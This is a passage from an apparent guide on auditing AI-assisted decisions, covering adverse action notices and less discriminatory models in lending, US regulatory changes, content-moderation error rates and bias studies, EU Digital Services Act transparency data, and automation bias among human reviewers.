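The auditor can draw a random sample of refusals and look up the information behind each stated reason. If the file contains nothing about credit history, the notice should not mention it. If the file contains a figure, the auditor should compare it with the applicant's original document, which would catch the misread payslip. This comparison is quicker if the software records where each figure came from and who changed it. National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline* reports that a vendor of such software recommends keeping these records.

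A reason in a refusal notice can be factually correct and still have played no part in the decision. To check, the auditor edits the file to remove every problem the notice cites, changes nothing else and runs the application again. Suppose the notice cites only high debt. If the system still refuses the applicant after the auditor lowers the debts to an acceptable level, the notice left out another factor that mattered. The auditor can then change other items one at a time to find it. As in any matched test, the auditor should also run some unchanged applications twice.

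If a lender uses a conventional score to make the decision and a language model only to draft the letter, the auditor should rerun the score and compare the factors that affected it with the wording of the letter. Many lenders identify those factors with a separate explanation technique. FinRegLab describes how lenders can check that a technique is reliable for their model and setting.

The auditor should then compare reasons between groups, using matched applications that the system refused in both versions. Average counts are not enough, because Qwen gave fewer reasons for minority-area versions and those reasons were still less informative. The auditor should separately count uses of "Other" and similar phrases, and notices that list most of the available reasons, since an applicant who receives six out of nine cannot tell which ones were decisive.

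### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If a gap in approvals remains, the lender can look for another model that predicts repayment about as well and has a smaller gap. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative, a concept from disparate-impact law. Until July 2026, Regulation B stated that a justified practice could still be unlawful if the lender could meet its need equally well by "means that are less disparate in their impact".

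The lender builds many versions of a model, with different inputs or settings, and tests them on past borrowers whose repayment outcomes it knows. In this invented example, each version chooses 1,000 of 2,000 borrowers, half of them from each group.

| Version | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Impact ratio | Defaults among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 50 |
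| Without years at current address | 560 | 440 | 0.79 | 51 |
| Also without existing debts | 520 | 480 | 0.92 | 80 |

Removing years at the current address closes two fifths of the gap in approval rates and adds one default per 1,000 loans. If a default costs $8,000, removing debts as well would raise the cost from $8,000 to $240,000, which gives a lender a good business reason to refuse.

For a language model, the versions to compare would be different prompts, input fields and underlying models. The comparison has to include accuracy, as Agarwal and colleagues' results show. Replacing Llama-3.1-8B with Mistral would cut the average gap from 12.0 points to 0.6, but nobody measured whether either model can predict repayment. Mistral also gave the useless answer "other" more often to minority-area applicants than to White-area ones.

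A lender that tries 500 versions and keeps the best one may have picked a lucky result, so it should confirm the choice on borrowers it did not use in the search. Small differences in accuracy are also hard to measure. Suppose each of the first two versions approves 60 borrowers that the other rejects, and 5 of one group and 6 of the other default. The true difference could be anything from about five fewer defaults to about seven more for the version with 6. The lender should decide in advance how many extra defaults it would accept and how many versions it will try, because someone can always propose another version.

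The search also makes some applicants worse off. In the example, 40 fewer people in group A get a loan. If the dropped input did not help to predict repayment, those 40 had no better claim to a loan than the 40 who replace them, but the lender should still expect complaints. The lender also has repayment data only for the people it accepted, and it may have to estimate their race from surnames and addresses.

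The legal objection is the most serious. Regulation B now forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies and that a lender designs or applies with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected characteristic. An opponent could argue that a lender has that intention if it chooses a model because it approves more Black borrowers. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a similar view of changes to hiring tests. A lender faces less legal risk if it never uses race as an input, drops only criteria that add little to the prediction, and records their low predictive value as the reason. It still needs legal advice before it begins, because no court has settled the question.

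### Disparate impact after the change to Regulation B

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which had recognised it for 49 years as the "effects test", in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no such test. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that deliberate discrimination and the intentional use of a proxy remain illegal. A lender that saw results like those of Agarwal and colleagues but left the minority percentage in its prompt would struggle to argue that the effect was unintended.

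The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only words and images aimed at applicants, so a lender's decisions about where to advertise no longer count as discouragement by themselves. The rule does not change the duty to send adverse action notices.

The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's wording prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that this outweighs lenders' and borrowers' long reliance on the old reading. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where a Supreme Court decision had already accepted disparate impact. Committee reports from the time refer to that decision, and Congress has since amended the Act repeatedly without rejecting disparate impact.

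The history favors the critics, but the text is harder for them. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims where a law refers to the consequences of an action and not just to the actor's state of mind. Federal employment law has such wording. Lawyers at Consumer Finance Monitor think the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks it and that the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

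The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, sued on 27 May 2026 to overturn the rule. They argue that it conflicts with the Act and that the CFPB broke required procedure, for example by giving the public only 32 days to comment. They did not ask the court in Washington to suspend the rule, so it applies while the case continues. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, and whichever side loses will probably appeal. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center represents them, so its analysis of the rule comes from one side of the dispute.

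Lenders still face disparate-impact claims under federal and state law. The Fair Housing Act allows them for mortgages and other loans secured on a home, although the federal housing department has proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. State laws may allow them for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may be unlawful there. A borrower can also bring such a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and ask the court to reject the CFPB's reading of the statute, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation.

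However, bank examiners are unlikely to find the problem, so a bank that does not measure its gaps may first learn of them from a lawsuit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, stopped examining for disparate impact in 2025. Under its instructions (OCC, 2025), examiners do not ask for a bank's own disparate-impact analysis, though they still look for disparate treatment.

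### Guidance for banks on generative AI

On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced their long-standing guidance on how banks should test and monitor their models. The new guidance, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, issued by the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2), excludes generative AI, including language models, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

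The exclusion can leave part of a loan decision outside the guidance. The guidance covers a conventional credit score, but not the language model that reads the payslip and supplies the income figure. A bank could validate the score thoroughly and still refuse people because of an unvalidated income figure, so an audit should cover both steps. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must manage these risks even where the guidance doesn't apply.

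On 4 November the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for artificial intelligence, following an executive order. The framework mainly covers generative AI and agents, and its scope includes credit decisions. The OCC (2026) suggests stronger controls, more direct human oversight and more independent validation where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC also suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework creates no new requirements for banks.

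Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, objects that the framework does not address the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The OCC acknowledges that AI can make an outcome harder to explain, and Regulation B already requires lenders to explain adverse credit decisions. But examiners have no instruction to check whether those explanations are true.

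State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In September 2026, their umbrella organisation published questions, document requests and risk levels that state examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### The rules of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Mortgage lenders face firmer demands from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two of the largest buyers of their home loans. A lender that breaks either company's rules risks losing the right to sell loans to it.

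Freddie Mac's *Guide Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) introduced an AI governance framework that took effect on 3 March 2026. According to JBizNews, the framework requires companies to identify, measure and manage risks that include bias, security weaknesses and poor performance, and to document who is responsible for them. Fannie Mae's letter *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) followed on 8 April and took effect on 6 August. It covers making and servicing loans, so it applies to models that write to borrowers in arrears. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026) reports that it also covers vendors' and subcontractors' AI. Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications* page shows that the letter was revised on 21 October, so a lender that wrote its policies for the August deadline should compare them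 with the current version.

These rules make lenders responsible for the models they rent, so lenders have a strong reason to demand test results and logs from vendors. But Agarwal and colleagues say both frameworks focus on outcomes. A lender could follow them, monitor its approval rates closely and still use a model like Mistral, which approved applicants from both kinds of neighbourhood at almost the same rate but more often gave refused applicants from minority areas the uninformative reason "other".

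## Auditing a content moderation workflow

Employers and lenders reject a large share of the people they assess, but on most platforms only a tiny share of posts break the rules, so an auditor can learn very little from a moderation system's overall accuracy.

### Why most flags can be wrong in a 99% accurate system

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts and 5,000 of them break the rules. A model flags 90% of those 5,000 (its recall) and 1% of the rest (its false positive rate).

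| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless posts | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

The model classifies 989,550 posts correctly, so it is 99% accurate, but a model that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate. Of the 14,450 posts the model flags, 9,950 are flagged wrongly, so its precision (the share of flags that are right) is only 31%.

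The reason is the low base rate, the share of all posts that break the rules. Harmless posts outnumber violating ones by 199 to one, so flagging 1% of the harmless posts produces more flags than catching 90% of the violating ones. For nine in ten flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.05%, or one harmless post in 2,000.

Suppose one group writes 100,000 of these posts and breaks the rules as often as everyone else, but the model wrongly flags 2% of its harmless posts. The group gets 1,990 wrong flags instead of 995, and only 18% of the flags on its posts are correct. The platform's overall accuracy falls from 98.96% to 98.86%, a change few readers of an annual report would notice.

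An auditor can estimate precision to within about three percentage points from a random sample of 1,000 flagged posts. Recall is harder because only about one in 2,000 unflagged posts breaks the rules, so the auditor should sample more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold for flagging. If the sample includes one in ten of these near misses and one in 1,000 of the other unflagged posts, each violation among the near misses counts as ten and each one among the others counts as 1,000. User complaints can't replace this sample because they leave out violations that nobody reported.

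### Over-removal and missed hate on Twitter

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on real posts. They sampled 540,000 tweets, covering eight languages and four countries, from all the public tweets posted on one day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X). Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's policy on hate. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

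The researchers tested widely used open models, the commercial scoring service Perspective API, and GPT-5.1. No cut-off gave both high precision and high recall in any language. A strict cut-off missed most of the hate, and a loose one flagged many harmless tweets. GPT-5.1, which answered only yes or no, had high recall but very low precision. The researchers gave it a single prompt with no worked examples, and stronger models have come out since, so this result doesn't show the best that language models can do.

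The table shows the best scoring model's average precision in each language, which is its precision averaged over cut-offs from strict to loose. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.003. The last column shows how much the human annotators agreed, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Language | Average precision | Agreement between annotators |
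|---|---|---|
| French | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Portuguese | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| German | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| English | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Arabic | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Indonesian | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Turkish | 0.02 | 0.65 |

Annotators agreed most about Turkish tweets, where the model did worst, so unclear labels probably don't explain its failure there. A platform that reports one figure for all languages would hide the problem from its Turkish users.

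The models were better at ranking tweets than at deciding which were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Reviewers who read that 3.2% would still see roughly 22 tweets for every hateful one, compared with about 345 if they read tweets at random.

Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, but scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than ordinary tweets. Users had deleted some of the missing tweets themselves, so Twitter removed fewer than these figures suggest.

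Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is money rather than technology. In their simulation, having people review the highest-ranked English tweets would prevent 80% of engagement with hate for about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. The simulation assumes that reviewers act quickly and judge correctly, and it uses one day of text from 2022. The result is good evidence for using models to sort a review queue, but it doesn't support letting them remove posts without human review.

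### The same sentence about different groups

A model can also apply one rule differently depending on whom a post is about. Wang and Song (2026) tested this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* by filling 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test set, with seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Four models available in September 2026 judged whether each sentence was hateful. On the full test set, each model scored above 95% for balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences.

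On the full set, one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and the range of uncertainty extended almost down to zero. Most of the original gap came from the mix of test items. Eight of the 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves, and the test set included such slurs for only some groups.

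The harm is still real. If some users write reclaimed slurs and others don't, a model that wrongly flags those words will remove more of the first group's posts, even if it treats the two groups' other posts alike. As in hiring, the auditor therefore needs a sample of real cases as well as the matched ones.

The gap in missed hate remained. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate but treated the same sentence about women as personal dislike. Both sentences say "like you", so reading the insult as aimed at one person would not justify treating them differently. Hy4's explanations showed this kind of contrast for 22 of the 30 templates in which it missed hate against women.

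Adding HateCheck's definition of hate to the prompt did not reliably close the gap, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess of missed hate against women was still 6.7 points, and the change was within the margin of error. The definition does not mention immigration status, and the excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A platform that pastes its policy into a prompt should therefore check which groups the policy leaves out, then rerun the whole test.

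The templates are short, artificial English sentences that have been public since 2021, so they may be in the models' training data. A platform can get a more relevant result by swapping the groups named in its own users' posts.

### Reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether four general language models and four systems built for moderation could separate reclaimed from derogatory uses of slurs. They used 100 posts for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women. At least five members of the targeted community labelled each post, and the majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of cases.

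Agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the anti-Black slur, where the best system reached 0.04. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that rate, and only when the prompt included definitions.

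Definitions improved the results of four systems and worsened those of two. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved the most after the researchers added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. But it also became more lenient towards derogatory posts. Its average estimate of the probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A platform that tracked only false positives would count this as a success, even if more abuse got through.

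The low scores should be treated with caution because the models are old and WildGuard was meant for screening conversations with chatbots. The annotators were also told to assume that the author belonged to the targeted group, but the basic prompt did not say so. Some of the disagreement may come from this difference in instructions. The prompt with definitions also included the assumption, so the test can't show which addition made the difference. Live systems often have the same disadvantage as models given the basic prompt, because they rarely have information about who wrote a post.

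### Who supplies the correct label

The community's own labels are also open to dispute. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) collected labels from 21 volunteers and found that members of the same community often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the anti-gay slur and 0.06 for the anti-Black slur. The volunteers came from networks for AI researchers, so they may not be typical users. Still, such low agreement makes it hard to treat one member's view, or even a narrow majority, as the correct answer, so a system that disagrees with the majority is not always wrong. WildGuard flagged nearly everything, so its result hardly depends on the labels.

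An auditor should ask labellers two separate questions: whether the platform's written rule forbids a post, and whether the rule should forbid it. Trained reviewers can answer the first by applying the policy, as the Twitter annotators did, though they agreed only moderately. People from the affected communities need to answer the second. Chance and Chang recommend involving communities in writing the policy and sending cases that depend on context to human reviewers. But a community's approval of a word doesn't excuse every use of it, because members sometimes use these slurs to insult one another.

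The auditor should keep every individual label and report error rates separately for posts on which labellers mostly agreed and posts on which they split. For example, a model might match 95% of the clear labels but only 55% of the disputed ones, a difference that an overall average would hide. It also helps to measure how often one labeller agrees with the majority of the others, since a model can hardly be expected to do much better. Where labellers split evenly, the auditor should check what the platform did with the post, because automatic removal is hard to defend whichever label is right.

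### The evidence that EU law creates

Platforms in the EU must produce some of the evidence an auditor needs. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires a platform to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts them because their content is illegal or breaks its terms. Restrictions include removing or demoting posts and suspending payments or accounts. The requirement does not apply to deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam.

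Platforms must send copies of their statements of reasons to the EU's public database "without undue delay" and without personal data. As of September 2026, the European Commission counted about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months. Platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The most common reason was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which is too vague to help an auditor much.

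Article 15 separately requires all but small companies to report on their moderation at least once a year and to include the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year, break accuracy down by official EU language, and undergo yearly independent audits. A common template has applied since July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the template's categories match those in the database so that people can check the reports against it.

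### Counts and accuracy figures that conflict

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes that comparison for the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements from eight platforms and the platforms' first reports in the new format. The table shows each source's count of the actions that five of the platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms. The two counts should match.

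| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, without adverts | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The sources also conflict about automation. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. X marked almost all its decisions as manual, even though it dated nearly all of them to the day the content appeared. The database's overall figure of 43% is therefore a poor measure of how much moderation is automated.

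Reported accuracy can also be high when a system misses almost every violation. YouTube reported 98.92% accuracy, 86.35% precision and 0.15% recall for user content. If all three figures describe the same posts, about 1.1% of those posts broke the rules. In a million such posts, the system would have caught 16 of about 10,800 violations and wrongly flagged two or three harmless posts. Flagging nothing would also have given 98.92% accuracy, because so few posts broke the rules.

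An auditor can do the same calculation for any platform. If *A* is accuracy, *P* is precision and *R* is recall, the share of cases that broke the rules is:

(1 − *A*) / (1 − *R* + *R*(1 − *P*) / *P*)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of cases that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
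| YouTube, without adverts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

TikTok probably measured its system on videos that had already been flagged, because it is implausible that 96% of all its videos break the rules. If so, its recall leaves out violations that were never flagged. Snapchat's figures cannot all describe the same cases, because 94% precision and 95% recall would make accuracy at least about 90%. They may be averages over different systems or countries. YouTube's recall may also rest on an unusual definition, so the auditor should ask for the four underlying counts (correct flags, wrong flags, missed violations and harmless posts left alone) before concluding that the system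 catches almost nothing.

Most platforms also failed to report errors properly by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages, but X covered only seven. Pinterest did not report errors by language or country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported them by country, which can hide a high error rate in one language. A figure for Belgium, for example, combines posts in Dutch, French and German.

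### Using the public data

An auditor inside a platform can draw a random sample of restrictions from the internal log and check that each one produced a statement, that the statement reached the database, and that the statement and its database entry both give the true reason for the restriction and role of automation. The auditor should also recalculate the published error rates from the original counts.

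Outsiders can look for sudden changes, such as a jump in removals the day after a model update, and for implausible records like X's. They should allow for late filing, because an apparent jump may only be a backlog. Trujillo and colleagues found a median delay of 30.9 days for X and 17.6 days for TikTok. Daily files stay available for 18 months, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so anyone planning a longer comparison needs to save them.

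The database does not contain the moderated content, so auditors cannot use it to tell whether a removal was right. It also omits the harmful and harmless posts that the platform did not act on, so they cannot calculate recall or a false positive rate. The statements do not identify users, so they cannot be used to check whether one group loses more posts than another. Appeals provide only some of the missing information. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the decisions that users contested internally, but contested decisions are not a random sample.

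Researchers who want the content can apply for access to internal data from the largest platforms. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* says national regulators vet the applicants, who must belong to a research institution and publish their results for free.

### Penalties that users may not notice

Users can see when a platform removes their post, but not when it shows the post to fewer people. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* defines shadow banning as a moderation penalty that the affected person cannot detect. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a statement of reasons for demoting a post only if they demote it because it is illegal or breaks their terms. A platform does not have to tell the user when it ranks a post low because a model predicts that few people will like it.

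Outsiders struggle to measure demotion. Tonneau and colleagues had no view counts, so they compared how many likes, replies and shares tweets received in their first ten minutes. Violent hateful tweets received no less engagement than comparable tweets, which suggests that Twitter was not consistently demoting them. An auditor inside the platform can list every signal that lowers a post's rank, check which ones trigger a statement, and count the posts each one affects. To measure the effect of demotion, the platform can exempt a small random share of low-risk posts and compare their views with those of similar demoted posts.

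Account penalties can magnify small differences in error rates. Suppose a platform suspends anyone whose posts get three flags in a month, without human review. If errors are independent, a user who writes 100 harmless posts in a month has an 8% chance of suspension when the false positive rate is 1%, and a 32% chance when it is 2%. The auditor should therefore measure wrongful suspensions per user as well as wrongful flags per post, and review every post that counted towards a suspension.

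That review is impossible if the platform has not kept the posts. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms outside court. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content in the vast majority of its account-suspension cases. A platform should keep the posts at least until the deadline for challenging a suspension has passed, subject to privacy law and any legal duty to delete them.

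### Duties in the UK and the US

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, act against it and handle complaints. The maximum fine is 10% of global turnover, which gives platforms a strong reason to remove illegal posts. Ofcom, the regulator, can require the largest services to publish transparency reports, but the Act does not create a public database of individual decisions, so an auditor of a UK service depends more on the platform's own log.

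US federal law imposes no general duty on platforms to explain removals or publish error rates. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from most lawsuits over what they remove or leave up. A 2021 Texas law requires the largest platforms to explain removals and offer appeals. The Supreme Court sent a challenge to that law back to the lower courts in 2024, so its current status is worth checking. A platform that also operates in the EU already has to produce statements of reasons there, and could keep the same records for its British and American users.

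## Checking human review and appeals, and repairing what is found

Many organisations that use a model to judge people rely on an employee to catch its mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject no applicants without human review. That review protects applicants only if the reviewer notices a bad recommendation and has the time and authority to overrule it.

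### What reviewers do with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to pick job applicants for interview. Each participant read a job description and five résumés. Four were from equally qualified men, two White and two of one other race (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was from an unqualified man. Participants had four minutes to pick three applicants, so anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to pick two men of one race and one of the other.

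Participants did this four times, first without advice and then with recommendations from a simulated AI. One set of recommendations was neutral. A moderately biased set copied or reversed the racial preferences that the researchers had measured in three real language models. A severely biased set recommended men of only one race. The table shows the estimated results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

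| Advice | How often the AI favoured White men | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White men | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White men | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White men | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White men | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted only the severe bias, and only slightly. Even those who called the recommendations poor sometimes shifted towards them. According to the university's summary, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. In the paper, however, this is only a trend, with no statistically significant difference between the individual conditions.

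The four qualified men were equally good, so participants never had to pass over a better candidate to follow the advice. The experiment shows that reviewers follow advice when candidates are closely matched, as they often are in hiring, but not that they would accept an obviously bad recommendation. The researchers also discarded 774 of 2,300 trials. In 345 of these the participant had picked the unqualified man, and the rest came from a batch with an error in the recommendations.

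Professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, contacted women and men at more equal rates than their software would have alone. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 searches for candidates between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a matching model recommended 100 CVs. Recruiters could check these recommendations or skip them, and could search the whole database either way. Women's chance of being contacted, divided by men's, would have been 0.70 if Jobindex had simply contacted the model's top candidates. It was 0.81 when recruiters skipped the recommendations and 0.85 when they checked them.

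Recruiters chose when to check, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the kinds of vacancy involved. A comparison within the vacancies where they checked is more reliable. In those vacancies, the ratio was 0.71 for the model's top candidates, 0.79 for the people recruiters contacted from the recommended list, and 0.88 for those they found by searching afterwards. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the model was not a chatbot.

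Review may have helped in the Danish system because Jobindex hid names, photos and gender from recruiters, and because recruiters could look beyond the model's list. By contrast, participants in Wilson and colleagues' study saw names that suggested race and had to choose from five people.

### Testing the reviewers

An employer or lender can test its reviewers by randomly showing some of them the model's output and others only the original file. Suppose reviewers agree with the model in 80% of cases when they can't see its output and in 95% when they can. Seeing the output has then removed three quarters of the disagreement. This may be because it corrected the reviewers' mistakes, so experts who see neither the output nor the decision should judge a sample of cases from both sets of reviewers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people may not agree on the right outcome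 in questions of fairness, which makes it hard to say whether the output misled anyone. The auditor can still compare the success rate of each group of applicants when reviewers see the output and when they don't.

A cheaper design needs only one reviewer per case. The reviewer records a judgement, the software then shows the model's, and the reviewer makes the final decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software engineering, recommends this order and suggests tracking how often the two judgements differ. People may stick to a judgement they have written down, so the auditor should use this design on a random sample and not assume the results reflect ordinary review.

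An auditor can test reviewers by planting known errors. The auditor takes a finished case with a verified answer, changes one thing in the model's output, such as leaving a nursing licence out of a résumé summary, and puts the case in the review queue. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol from scientific research, also compares how reviewers do after a neutral request and after an explicit request to look for errors. If they catch 40% of the errors after a neutral request and 90% when told to look, they have the skill but do not normally check. Reviewers should know that some cases are tests, and the software must stop the planted cases before they affect a real person.

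Asking reviewers how careful they are is no substitute for testing whether they catch errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which studied programmers working with AI agents, separates how thorough people think they were, what they visibly did to check, and whether they fixed a planted defect. A recruiter can likewise feel confident and open every résumé but still miss the licence.

The auditor should compare the median time reviewers spend on a case with the time a competent reviewer needs without the model. A recruiter who clears 200 summaries in an hour spends 18 seconds on each, which is too little to read the résumés. A long time is weaker evidence of how carefully someone reviewed a case, because the file may have been left open while the reviewer was away.

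An overall override rate can hide differences in how reviewers treat each group. Suppose they approve 8% of the men the model rejected but only 2% of the women. For each group, the auditor should count these approvals separately from cases where the reviewer turned down someone the model had recommended, since differences between groups can offset each other when the two kinds of override are combined.

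Human reviewers can let a system's bias affect their decisions even when they often disagree with it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some had advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The professionals followed both systems about equally. Even when a system graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet professionals working alone favoured women, while those with the biased system favoured men. Their own preferences also affected their choices, with or without advice. The experiment dates from 2023 and used older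 machine-learning models.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Each row below describes 1,000 outputs and an override rate of 2%.

| Situation | Model's errors | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct outputs the reviewer overturns | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor model, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Good model, poor reviewer | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

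*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That holds over thousands of cases but not over a few. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 cases will include no errors for the reviewer to override.

Planted errors help the auditor interpret the override rate. If reviewers override 2% of outputs, are right whenever they do, and catch half of the planted errors, the model is probably wrong about 4% of the time and reviewers miss half of its errors. This assumes planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the auditor should model them on mistakes already found in the live system.

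### Appeals as evidence

People who complain know things the reviewer does not, such as whether they hold a required licence or meant a post as a joke. The auditor should collect complaints from every channel, including replies to rejection emails, and match each one to a decision point. A single confirmed error is a reason to search other files for the same fault.

Content moderation produces by far the most appeal data. In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

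The 30% reversal rate covers only contested decisions, so it does not show that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong. Users contest a small share of decisions, and they are more likely to contest one that looks wrong to them. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million decisions by eight platforms in half a year, and the Commission's database recently held about 3.8 billion from 367 platforms for a similar period. At those rates, platforms would make between 2.5 billion and 15 billion decisions in two years, and the 165 million contested decisions would be roughly 1% to 7% of them. The outcome of an appeal is also only the platform's second opinion, which can wrongly reverse or wrongly uphold the first decision.

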